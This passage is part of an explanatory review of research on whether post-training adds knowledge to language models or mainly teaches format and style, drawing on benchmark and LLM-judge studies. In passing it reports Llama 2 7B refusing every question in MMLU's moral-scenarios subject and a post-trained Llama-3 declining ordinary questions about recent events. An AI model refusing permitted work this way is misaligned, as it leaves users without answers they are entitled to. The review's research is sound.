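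A model is unlikely to learn that much mathematics from one answer and its own majority votes, so most of the Llama model's gain probably came from format and from abilities it already had. Part of the gain may also come from differences in testing, because the 0.6% comes from an earlier paper. Such differences may also affect the scores of a fine-tuned version of that model, which had a published score of 50.0% but scored 46.3% in Wang and Heckel's test after the shared preparation. The gap between the two models shrank from 49 points to six.

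Wang and Heckel infer more broadly that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity with the task. In published results, fine-tuned versions of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B led it by 27 points on average, and this lead almost vanished once all the models had received the same preparation. But that preparation includes 300 steps of reinforcement learning on maths questions, which is itself post-training, so it may have given the base model some of what the others had already gained from fine-tuning. A version fine-tuned on written solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, kept its lead. Preparing the models on test questions doesn't seem to have inflated their scores much, since they did almost as well on questions left out of the preparation.

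### Practice at multiple choice

Letter scoring has no parse rate, because the program always gets four probabilities to compare. Something similar can still go wrong when a model knows an answer but fails to connect it with its letter. If it makes the connection on a share s of the questions and guesses on the rest, and would be right with probability a whenever it makes the connection, a four-option test gives

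score = s × a + (1 − s) × 25%.

If a is 60% and s is one half, the score is 42.5%. The score rises to 60% if the model learns to use the letters every time. Solved examples in the prompt should also help, but they aren't always enough.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, including five solved examples in each MMLU prompt. With the same pretraining compute, models released after November 2023 beat older ones by about seven points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, which for MMLU was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, with some rising ten points or more from chance level, and the gap closed on both benchmarks.

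To see what the newer models had been better at, the team scored the same questions in two ways, once by the full text of the answers, without listing the options, and once by letter. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

| Test | Full texts | Letters | Letters, after shared practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday scene continues) | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
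| MMLU | 0.8 | about 7 | 0.5 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models score higher on MMLU largely because they are better at answering multiple-choice questions and "not because they necessarily 'know more'".

The 100,000 practice questions probably teach few of the facts that MMLU needs, though they may teach others. Wang and Heckel point out that the practice set consists largely of reading-comprehension questions, whereas MMLU tests general knowledge. The result with full texts also supports the format explanation, because the newer models' advantage disappeared there without any practice.

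The skill can be specific to the number of answer options. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have ten options, the shared practice reduced the gap only from 3.6 points to 2.4. Most of the practice questions had four options, so the models had practised choosing A to D but not the later letters. When the team cut MMLU-Pro to four options, practice reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant.

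*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) offers further evidence that multiple choice is partly a separate skill. It tracks when a model becomes able to retrieve facts in different tasks during pretraining. The model could complete a sentence with the right fact at 70,000 training steps, answer an open question at 85,000, and answer a multiple-choice question at 99,000. A negated form of multiple choice took 868,000 steps. For facts that the model had first retrieved in another task, multiple choice worked in 72.3% of cases by the time it should have.

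These findings show that training can substantially raise a multiple-choice score by teaching a format, which fits the hypothesis that post-training mainly teaches format. But if the hypothesis is right, post-training should also raise the MMLU score of any base model that still handles lettered options badly with five solved examples in the prompt. The score should stay flat only if the base model has already mastered the format.

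Many newer base models have already seen instructions and question-answer text, because their developers include it in pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give Qwen 1.5 as an example, and Olmo 3 did the same. So post-training may leave a modern model's MMLU score flat partly because the model already learned in pretraining some of what earlier models learned in post-training. This also makes it more plausible that Vicuna-7B's large MMLU gain came from learning the format, since its base model dates from early 2023. However, conversations give less practice with lettered options than exam questions do.

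Practice on a benchmark's training questions also narrows differences between base models and their own post-trained versions. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models on the training questions of each of 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They then measured how similarly the benchmarks ranked the models, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Similarity rose from 0.52 to 0.76. In one of the paper's rankings, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B were 22 places apart before this fine-tuning and adjacent after it. Other pairs, such as the two versions of Gemma-7B, remained well apart, so equal practice doesn't remove every effect of post-training.

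### The first token and the written answer

Lin and colleagues found that chat tuning changes the opening tokens of a response more than the later ones. Letter scoring uses only the first token, so it may seem odd that the score can stay flat.

Accuracy can stay flat partly because the program compares only the probabilities of the answer letters. Suppose post-training makes the model in the worked example begin 96% of its replies with "Sure", and the letters share the remaining 4% in the same proportions as before. B now has a probability of only 2%, but the program ignores "Sure" and still picks B as the most probable letter. However, the model now almost never begins with a letter, so its ranking of the letters at that position may be a poor predictor of the answer it would go on to write.

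*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the most probable letter at the first position of a model's response differs from the option the model chooses in its written response. The researchers gave six instruction-tuned models MMLU questions without solved examples and asked for a single letter. They used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in each written response. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) added Gemma 7B. All the models in the table are the instruction-tuned versions.

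| Model | First token and written answer disagree | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

The choice of method barely affects accuracy for the two Mistral models, but it changes Gemma's by more than 20 points, and Gemma's first-token score is only five points above chance. Part of the reason is simply that Gemma usually began its reply with the word "Answer:", and the Llama 2 models always began with a space. When the researchers instead read a later token, where the letter should have been, the results became only slightly more robust and were still less robust than the written answers.

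Scoring a model by its written answers can also mislead. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written answers scored zero there, though the first-token method could still record a choice. Such refusals are a clear case of post-training lowering a score without removing knowledge.

Neither study tested base models, so they don't show how much post-training contributed to the disagreement between first-token choices and written answers. Both also left out the solved examples that usually come before an MMLU question and make a letter the obvious next token, so the disagreement is probably smaller in the standard test. But examples can also bias the choice of letter. When the prompt contained a dummy question followed by "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's first-token choice on a set of opinion questions was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers varied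 more. This bias should be weaker in a test with several real examples whose correct letters differ.

Post-training can change scores differently under the two methods. A base model and its chat version might have the same first-token accuracy while the chat version gives better written answers. First-token accuracy might also fall because the chat version now starts its responses with "Answer:". Testing both models by both methods, with the same examples in the prompt, would show which has happened.

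### Other explanations of a flat score

Even with careful scoring, accuracy can stay flat for reasons that have nothing to do with where knowledge comes from.

Gains and losses may cancel out, as they nearly did for Llama 3.1 8B in Harmon and colleagues' comparison. If 120 answers flip on a 1,000-question test, and each flip is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the score would typically change by about 11 questions (the square root of 120), or 1.1 percentage points, so chance alone could explain a nearly flat score. Researchers can find the flips by comparing answers question by question, then ask each question several times with the options in a different order. An answer that keeps changing suggests a guess, while one that was always right before post-training and is always wrong afterwards suggests a real loss.

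The training data may also be unrelated to the exam, as most of the 3,000 conversations used to train the small Vicuna-7B probably were. To separate this explanation from the hypothesis, researchers could post-train a model on the tested facts, worded differently from the exam, and see whether its score rises. If the hypothesis is right, the score should improve little beyond what practice with the format would produce.

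Developers may have kept the score from falling. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT by mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, and less visible choices can have the same result. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned their 56 models, accuracy fell for Qwen 2 and four other models, so they repeated the training with a peak learning rate ten times lower. This correction was sensible, but it also removed the falls from their results. A company that tests many versions of a chat model and releases one that does well on MMLU applies the same kind of selection, so the public sees few of the falls.

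Developers' aims have also changed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that developers of chat models from early to mid 2023, such as Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, put human preference ahead of benchmark results, while developers later used post-training explicitly to improve those results. A flat score from 2023 can therefore mean that developers weren't trying to raise it, whereas one from 2025 can mean that they tried and failed. Researchers could remove the effect of selection by fixing the data and settings before looking at any benchmark results, and publishing the scores of every version they train.

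Finally, a score may stay flat because it starts near the top or bottom of the scale. OpenAI reports that the base version of GPT-4 scored 96.3% on ARC Challenge, so post-training could add at most 3.7 points, and fewer if some of the official answers are wrong. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' tests, every model in the Pythia family scored at about chance on MMLU before the shared practice, so its score could not show a gain or loss of knowledge. An exam avoids both problems if the base model can handle its format and scores near the middle of the scale.

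A flat score is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because scores could also stay flat if changes cancelled out, the training data was irrelevant to the test, or developers took care to prevent a drop. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a flat MMLU score is 90% likely if the hypothesis is true and 80% likely if it is false. A flat score would then raise someone's confidence in the hypothesis from 50% to only 53%. Training on the tested facts or skills would be a stronger test. If the hypothesis is true, scores should still change little beyond the effect of format, while its critics would expect a clear rise.

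## Experiments on what judges reward

The superficial alignment hypothesis can explain why judged scores rise while exam scores stay flat only if judges reward the format and style that post-training supposedly teaches. URIAL showed that a prompt can raise judges' ratings without adding knowledge to the model, but the prompt changed the content of the answers as well as their style. Later experiments tried to separate the effects of content and style by editing answers in controlled ways and by comparing judges' verdicts with objective scores.

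### Judged and objective scores after DPO

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, measured judged and objective scores before and after preference tuning. They applied DPO with the same preference data to three versions of Llama-3-8B, each fine-tuned on a different instruction dataset. The judged score came from Arena-Hard, where a version of GPT-4 compares the model's response with one from an older version of GPT-4. The objective scores came from SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style"), which the team built by combining existing benchmarks with known answers. It gives separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The table shows each score before and after DPO.

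| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

Arena-Hard scores rose by 8.1, 22.8 and 4.6 points, while world-knowledge scores fell by 1.0, 1.8 and 1.8. This is close to the usual pattern, except that the "stable" scores declined slightly. Feuer and colleagues describe the losses as usually statistically significant, and the Magpie model lost nearly 8% of its world-knowledge score. All changes in instruction following were within the margin of error.

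"World knowledge" is a misleading name for the score that fell, because it includes competition maths, coding and reasoning puzzles as well as MMLU-Pro. A model could lose points on it without forgetting any facts. DPO also doesn't always lower scores on this kind of test. It raised Olmo 3's scores on MATH and GPQA, and SOS-Bench draws on both. When Feuer and colleagues tuned the UltraChat model with ORPO, another preference tuning method, instead of DPO, its world knowledge score rose by 0.4 points.

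Feuer and colleagues also compared models fine-tuned on datasets of very different sizes. Models trained on larger datasets scored higher on world knowledge, instruction following and safety, with the largest gains in instruction following. Only Arena-Hard scores didn't follow this trend. The team presents these results as evidence against LIMA's claim that a few examples suffice. The results also strengthen the suspicion that LIMA's plateau came from relying on a judge.

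However, the datasets differed in content as well as size, so this was not a controlled test of quantity. Variety also mattered, as a model fine-tuned on 400,000 maths examples scored only 3.3% on maths tests, against 13.8% for Meta's general-purpose Llama 3 Instruct. Zhou and colleagues had also found that varied prompts help, so the two teams disagree mainly about quantity.

### Editing one model's answers

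To find out what the judge was rewarding, Feuer and colleagues altered answers from the DPO-trained Magpie model and had them judged again. GPT-4o mini rewrote each answer in a different style and was told to leave the facts alone. For another version, the researchers themselves changed one important fact in each answer. GPT-4o mini was also the judge, to save money. The table gives each loss as a percentage of the original score.

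| Change to the answers | Fall in judged score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One fact made wrong | 13% |
| As concise as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges punish unusual style severely and are fairly lenient about major factual errors. However, the edits they compared differed greatly in size. In the example they publish, a user asks about building a chatbot that answers questions from spreadsheets and PDF files. The factual edit changes one line of a long answer, so that it recommends formatting the data inconsistently instead of consistently, and a human reader could easily miss it. The sarcastic version mocks the user in almost every line.

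The concise version also lost content. In the same example, it names two software libraries for reading PDF files but no longer explains what each is for, so some of the 63% may be a penalty for leaving out useful information. The penalty for sarcasm partly reflects the judge's instructions, which asked for a friendly tone. The bland rewrite fits the paper's title poorly, because it changed the style of every answer but lowered scores less than a single wrong fact did.

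In a separate test on another model's answers, adding references to make the answers look authoritative lowered the judged score by almost half. The judge often called the references unnecessary.

A fairer comparison would vary the number of errors, as *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) did by gradually adding factual errors to answers. Scores from a small judge, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, fell as the errors increased, with a correlation of −0.63 or −0.79 depending on the measure. Although this judge, unlike Arena-Hard's, had a correct answer to compare with, it detected errors less reliably than other automatic methods. So judges do react to errors, though perhaps less than they should. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) likewise cites research in which judges missed edits that should have changed their verdicts.

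### Ratings of style and overall ratings

Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to compare responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. They then correlated each rating with the overall score across models, using four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic. The average correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness.

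The correlation of 0.999 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same judge gave both ratings in the same reply. A judge that prefers a response overall may rate its style highly for that reason. This seems likely here, because the judge evidently did not apply the definition of good style in its instructions, which was varied and creative writing without long lists, generic introductions or pat summaries. The Magpie model's published answer opens by calling the user's idea fantastic, continues with one list after another and ends with a summary, yet this model ranked first overall and must therefore have ranked first for style too.

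The models also ranged from the tiny OPT-125M to GPT-4. Better models in such a group tend to be better at almost everything, so even correctness correlated strongly with the overall score. In the 12,000 individual GPT-4o judgements the team analysed, correctness, completeness and style mostly rose and fell together, so we can't tell from the ratings which of the three determined the verdict.

### A judge that preferred wrong answers

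Raghavendra and colleagues found that a judge's preferences directly conflicted with scores from an answer key. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a particular task. They tested the models on GSM8K and on SubQA, whose questions require combining two facts, such as which government post a film's lead actress later held. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers using LIMA's judging prompt.

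| Test | Accuracy: LIMA data | Accuracy: task data | Judge prefers LIMA model | Judge prefers task model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

On GSM8K, the model that answered correctly a third as often as the other won almost every comparison that had a winner. The printed shares add up to 98.84%, perhaps because some verdicts were unreadable, but the missing 1.16% is too small to matter.

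The judge preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16.2% of the questions. The maths model got 46.5% of the questions right and the LIMA model got 14.7%, so the maths model must have been right and the LIMA model wrong on at least 31.8%. The LIMA model won all but 15.6% of the comparisons, so it must have won at least 16.2% (31.8 minus 15.6) with a wrong answer against a right one. Some of its other wins could have come on questions that both models got right or both got wrong, where style is a reasonable way to decide.

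The formats probably contributed to the 0.24% result. The maths examples taught a terse layout, with short sub-questions, asterisks, calculations and a final number after a row of hash signs, while LIMA's examples taught complete, friendly explanations. GPT-4o may have treated the maths model's layout as a defect without checking the arithmetic. Still, the result is so low that the experiment is worth repeating with a judge that has to solve each problem first.

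On SubQA, the judge preferred the more accurate model by almost three to one. The test had only 100 questions, but that margin is too large to be chance. The task-trained model wrote its steps in fairly ordinary sentences, so there was less difference in style to influence the judge. GPT-4o may also have been able to answer many of the questions itself. Judges evidently don't always favor style over accuracy, and their reliability depends on the task and on how strange the correct answer looks.

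The result supports the idea that learning a chat style can raise a model's judged score without making it more accurate. It gives less support to the rest of the hypothesis, because a thousand maths examples raised accuracy far more than a thousand chat examples did. That difference would still fit the hypothesis if the maths examples only taught the expected layout or elicited an ability the model already had.

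### How win rates amplify small preferences

Judged scores could rise sharply even if nothing were known about where a model's knowledge comes from. The usual way to turn comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Chatbot Arena, sets out as follows. Each model i has a strength πᵢ, and its chance of beating model j is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

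Elo ratings put these strengths on a scale where a lead of d points gives a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). Two equal models each win 50% of the time, and a 100-point lead raises the stronger model's win rate to 64%.

A win rate measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses, however slightly, so a small improvement in style that shows up in nearly every response can raise it more than a new fact that matters in very few. Suppose two models answer 100 questions equally well, but one always lays out its answers a little more clearly. If the judge prefers the clearer answer in 80 comparisons and chooses at random in the other 20, that model wins about 90. If the only difference is instead that one model knows a fact that decides four of the questions, and the judge chooses at random on the other 96, the better-informed model wins only about 52.

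Exam scores have no such amplification, because a correct answer counts the same however well the model presents it. So a judged score could rise much more than an exam score even if post-training had added some knowledge. The same amplification would apply to any slight but consistent gain in something the judge rewards, including thoroughness or following instructions, which may be real skills.

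If Feuer and colleagues' scores are treated as win rates and converted to Elo points, the rises from 4.3% to 12.4% and from 18.0% to 40.8% are both about 200 points. DPO apparently strengthened the judge's preference by the same amount for both models, although one gained nearly three times as many percentage points. The third rise, from 9.2% to 13.8%, is only about 80 points, but another table in the paper gives that model's starting score as 4.4%, which would make its gain about 220.

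Comparing responses side by side may itself make a judge pay more attention to style. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that judges favoured long answers and an authoritative tone more when they compared two responses than when they scored each alone. Having the judge reason about each response separately before comparing them reduced this bias.

### Training on chat-arena data

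*The Leaderboard Illusion* also tested the effect of training on conversations from Chatbot Arena. The researchers fine-tuned Cohere's 7B base model three times, for the same number of steps, and varied only the share of the data that came from the arena. The rest was a general mixture that included maths and code. GPT-4o compared each model's responses with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard's 500 questions.

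| Share of arena data | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a gain of about 200 Elo points, while MMLU fell slightly and then partly recovered. This is among the clearest examples of the pattern because the base model and the amount of training stayed the same. As in Olmo 3's experiments with chat data, the training data determined which score changed.

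The arena data may have taught the model more than style. Arena-Hard's questions come from Chatbot Arena, so the model may also have learnt about the subjects and tasks that Chatbot Arena's users favour. The study found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Its researchers regard the gain as a sign of possible overfitting to one kind of test, but some of it could be a real improvement for people who ask similar questions.

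Training for an arena can also raise both kinds of score. *Arena Learning* (2024) trained a 7B model, WizardLM-β, on simulated contests between chatbots. During training, its length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate rose from 8.2% to 34.2%, and its average on a set of tests including ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA rose from 57.8% to 68.1%. A score that rises ten points is hard to call stable, but the average alone doesn't show whether the gain came from knowledge, practice with the format, or a test such as TruthfulQA that responds to style.

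### Correcting for length and formatting

If judges like long answers, evaluators can try to remove the effect of length. One method is to fit a statistical model in which the odds of winning depend on the language models' strengths and the difference in length between their responses, then set that difference to zero and calculate the win rate. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval corrects for length in this way, and evaluators can do the same for headings, lists and bold text.

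Olmo 3's win rate doubled under DPO even with AlpacaEval's correction for length, so length can't explain the whole rise in judged scores. But Lake and colleagues found that chat models' answers can be longer because they say more, in which case correcting for length removes some of the credit they deserve.

A more direct approach is to write pairs of answers that differ in only one respect. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges released in 2024 and 2025 this way. Some pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the code chatbots use for headings, lists and bold text. In other pairs, one answer was almost three times as long but added no facts. The correct verdict was a tie in both cases. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the markdown or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

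| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, while their preferences on length varied. Chat training often teaches a model to use headings and lists, so a post-trained model could win many comparisons against a base model on formatting alone, depending on the judge.

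People seem to care less about formatting than the judges do. Two annotators looked at 30 of the markdown pairs and preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges with the strongest preference for it. With so few human judgements, the 57% could easily be wrong by ten points or more. Soumik also instructed the judges to analyse the answers step by step before deciding. This helped but did not solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown fell from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49.

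The same judges did much better when one answer was clearly superior. They nearly always preferred a complete answer over a version of it cut off partway. On LLMBar, where the worse answer in each pair has some superficial appeal, they chose the better one 67% to 84% of the time with basic instructions. Analysing the answers step by step raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%. A judge with a strong preference between two equally good answers may therefore still choose the better one when their quality differs.

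### What newer judges weigh

The judges in Feuer and colleagues' experiments date from 2023 and 2024. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models as judges on about 50,000 pairs of responses. These included recent open models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but no GPT, Claude or Gemini model. Each judge chose a winner for every pair and, in separate requests, picked the response that had more of each of 87 qualities, from factual accuracy to warmth. The separate requests avoid one weakness of Feuer and colleagues' design, which collected the ratings and the verdict in a single reply.

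Cao and colleagues then calculated how well each quality predicted a judge's choices when all 87 were considered together. The weights in the table show how strongly each quality predicted those choices, but not whether the judge favored or disfavored it. The average weight is 1. The last column shows how often the response with more of the quality was also labeled as better in the original datasets, whose labels come from people, other AI models and benchmark answer keys.

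| Quality | Weight in judges' choices | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer correctness | 3.94 | 78.8% |
| Instruction adherence | 2.28 | 72.7% |
| Clarity | 1.56 | 70.6% |
| Factual accuracy | 1.15 | 73.7% |
| Formatting | 0.41 | 61.2% |

Correctness of the final answer mattered far more than formatting, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that style outweighs substance. Formatting did have the largest positive weight for Mistral Small, and Gemma 3 gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. But most of these judges gave the most weight to whether a response was right, did what the user asked, or took a sensible approach.

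These weights describe a judge's beliefs about a response, which may be wrong. Clear writing can make a mistaken answer seem correct, in which case the analysis would attribute an effect of style to correctness. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which final answer was more correct in only 66% of the cases where both had a settled view, compared with about 85% for formatting. Different opinions about correctness may have caused the different choices, or a judge's liking for one response may have influenced both its opinion and its choice.

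Cao and colleagues' pairs also weren't chosen to compare base models with their post-trained versions. If both responses come from competent chatbots, their styles may be so similar that judges choose based on correctness more often. A base model that repeats itself and an assistant that answers the question differ much more in style.

### Presentation as part of quality

A defender of judged scores can reply that clear presentation is part of what makes an answer good. Someone who asks how a mortgage works needs an explanation they can follow, and correct facts presented confusingly don't help much. In Cao and colleagues' data, the clearer response matched the original label about 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the more factually accurate one. Clarity and accuracy often go together, so these figures can't isolate the value of clarity, but they give no reason to treat it as a mere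 distraction.

The reply is convincing for many everyday requests and compatible with the superficial alignment hypothesis. Post-training could make answers clearer and more useful without adding knowledge, and a judge would be right to reward that. The reply is much less convincing when a judge prefers a wrong answer to a right one, as GPT-4o did in at least 16% of the GSM8K comparisons. A clear explanation of a wrong calculation may do more harm than a confusing one, because the reader is more likely to believe it.

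## Training experiments in which objective scores rise

If post-training teaches only format and style, scores based on an answer key should stop rising once the model has learnt the required answer format, because tone doesn't affect them. Several research teams have trained models well past that point, and the scores kept rising.

### Accuracy and the number of examples

Raghavendra and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o preferred the less accurate of two models on GSM8K, also measured how accuracy changes as the fine-tuning set grows. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on 100, 500, 1,000 and so on up to 10,000 examples of a skill, or until the data ran out. The tests were GSM8K for maths, SubQA for questions that combine two facts, HumanEval+ for short programs, and IFEval for instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit.

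Accuracy, P, closely followed a power law in the number of examples, D:

P = a × D^(1/b),

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each model and skill. Under this law, every tenfold increase in examples multiplies accuracy by the same factor, 10^(1/b). The table gives the resulting gains, calculated from the published constants. They are relative, so a gain of 35% would take an accuracy of 40% to 54%.

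| Skill and training data | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 35% | 59% | 52% |
| Two-step questions | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Coding | 10% | 14% | 38% |
| Instructions, demanding examples (Conifer) | 21% | 28% | 26% |
| Instructions, simpler examples (Dolly) | 12% | 16% | 17% |

For Llama-3-8B on maths, the fitted curve rises from about 36% at 100 examples to 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500, the whole training set. Zhou and colleagues, who used a judge to score responses, found a plateau instead. For the same model on coding, the curve rises only from 33% to 40% between 100 and 10,000 examples. A developer might reasonably call that a plateau, so the evidence against the claim that a few examples suffice is much stronger for some skills than for others.

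The power law is uncertain because each curve passes through only a handful of points, and another slowly rising curve might fit them just as well. The maths curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples, so it must flatten before then. The maths training and test questions also come from the same collection, so a model could learn patterns specific to that collection. Raghavendra and colleagues checked for leaked test questions with GSM1k, a newer set of comparable problems, and saw a similar trend.

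Some of the study's results support the hypothesis's emphasis on pretraining. A better base model stayed ahead at every training set size. By the fitted curves, Llama-2-70B scores about 44% on GSM8K after 100 examples, while Llama-2-7B scores about 21% after 7,500.

### Which errors disappear

Scores could still rise because models are learning the answer format, if that takes thousands of examples. To check, Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers Llama-3 models gave after training on 0, 100 and 1,000 examples and on the full training set. They then used GPT-4o to check each answer for formatting that differed from the training examples, reasoning errors and, for maths, arithmetic errors. An answer could have more than one type of error.

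Format errors fell sharply after 100 training examples and then changed little, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew. So the models learnt the format early, and most of the later gain in accuracy came from fewer reasoning and arithmetic errors.

The team also reports how closely each kind of error tracked the total number of mistakes. For maths, r² (the share of variation that a straight line explains) was 0.98 for reasoning errors and 0.93 for format errors. These correlations add little, because two quantities that both fall will correlate strongly across only four training sizes, and nearly every wrong answer to a maths problem contains a mistake in reasoning or arithmetic. The different timing of the two declines is much better evidence.

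The models saw no solved examples in their prompts, so a few-shot prompt might have produced some of the gain from the first 100 training examples. The later gain is harder to explain this way. But the team scored single attempts, and a model that fails on one attempt might succeed on another, so more training could have either improved the models' reasoning or made them use good reasoning more reliably.

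### Teaching a model the news

Skills are difficult to use as evidence because nobody knows exactly what a base model could already do. Facts about events after the pretraining data ends are better evidence because they cannot have been in that data. Raghavendra and colleagues therefore wrote two questions about each of 100 news events from after March 2023, when the data for Llama-3-8B ended. One question was direct, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). The other required two steps, such as who that artist's father is.

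They tested the base model and a copy fine-tuned to answer two-step questions by first recalling a relevant fact. The fine-tuning data included no news from after the cutoff. They then supplied the events in different ways. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| How the model received the events | Base: direct | Base: two-step | Reasoning-tuned: direct | Reasoning-tuned: two-step |
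|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| Training on the events as plain text | 35 | 16 | 34 | 39 |
| Training on the direct questions, with event and answer | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| The event in the prompt, no training on it | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

The rise on direct questions is mostly memorisation, because the test repeats the training questions. The two-step questions are a better test, since the models never trained on them. Fine-tuning on the events raised accuracy on the two-step questions by 25 points for the base model and 28 for the reasoning-tuned one. With 100 questions, each figure could easily be off by five points or more, but the gains are too large to be noise. The models learned new facts from fine-tuning and could use some of them to answer a different kind of question.

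This result refutes the claim that knowledge comes *entirely* from pretraining. It doesn't refute Zhou and colleagues' "almost entirely", because 100 facts add very little to what the model already held. The result also shouldn't be very surprising, since supervised fine-tuning has the same training objective as pretraining. In this experiment, fine-tuning on questions and answers worked better than continued training on plain text about the events.

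The reasoning-tuned model scored 32% before learning about any of the events, which is surprisingly high. Some answers may have been easy to guess, such as a famous singer for a question about streaming, or some of the news may have been in the pretraining data after all. Either would inflate the starting scores but wouldn't explain the later gains.

In the bottom row, the prompt contains the event, so the model does not need to have stored it. The base model answered only 34% of the two-step questions correctly, against 71% for the reasoning-tuned version, which was trained on such questions. A base model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 chat examples reached 48%, so chat training closed a bit more than a third of the gap. Some of the reasoning-tuned model's advantage may come from familiarity, because its training questions had the same structure as the test.

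Style also lowered a score in this experiment. The team tried to teach the events to Meta's post-trained version of Llama-3-8B, but the model did poorly because Meta's training had taught it to decline questions about events after its cutoff.

### Good performance and maximum performance

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replied to the scaling study in 2026. In their view, critics assume that a model which already has a capability should reach its best score after very little training, but the hypothesis need not claim this. They restate it as the claim that a small amount of added information is enough to get *relatively high* performance from a pretrained model on many difficult tasks. This version allows that the last few points on a test may need far more information. They adapted Olmo 3 32B to score 78.4% on GSM8K with a program about the size of one image file, and much longer programs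 did not substantially improve the score.

This is a good answer to the objection that a few examples don't saturate performance, and Zhou and colleagues never said they would. But it doesn't specify how high a score must be to count as "relatively high". Llama-3-8B scores roughly 36% on GSM8K after 100 examples, which is far above zero but still means it gets most of the problems wrong. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't set a threshold because they see no principled way to choose one.

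The reply also does not explain flat exam scores, because it is consistent with accuracy rising from 36% to 62% as developers add examples. The news experiment is a separate problem, because no short prompt or small adapter could have brought out facts that the base model had never seen.

Supporters of the hypothesis can point to evidence from reasoning as well as chat. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite *LIMO* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that a few examples can adapt a model to complex tasks. *LIMO* applied LIMA's approach to competition maths, using fewer than a thousand carefully chosen solutions. How much such a small set helps must depend on the starting model. Llama-3-8B still got more than half of GSM8K's school maths problems wrong after training on 1,000 examples, and developers have since put much more worked mathematics into the earlier stages of training, as Olmo 3's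 did.

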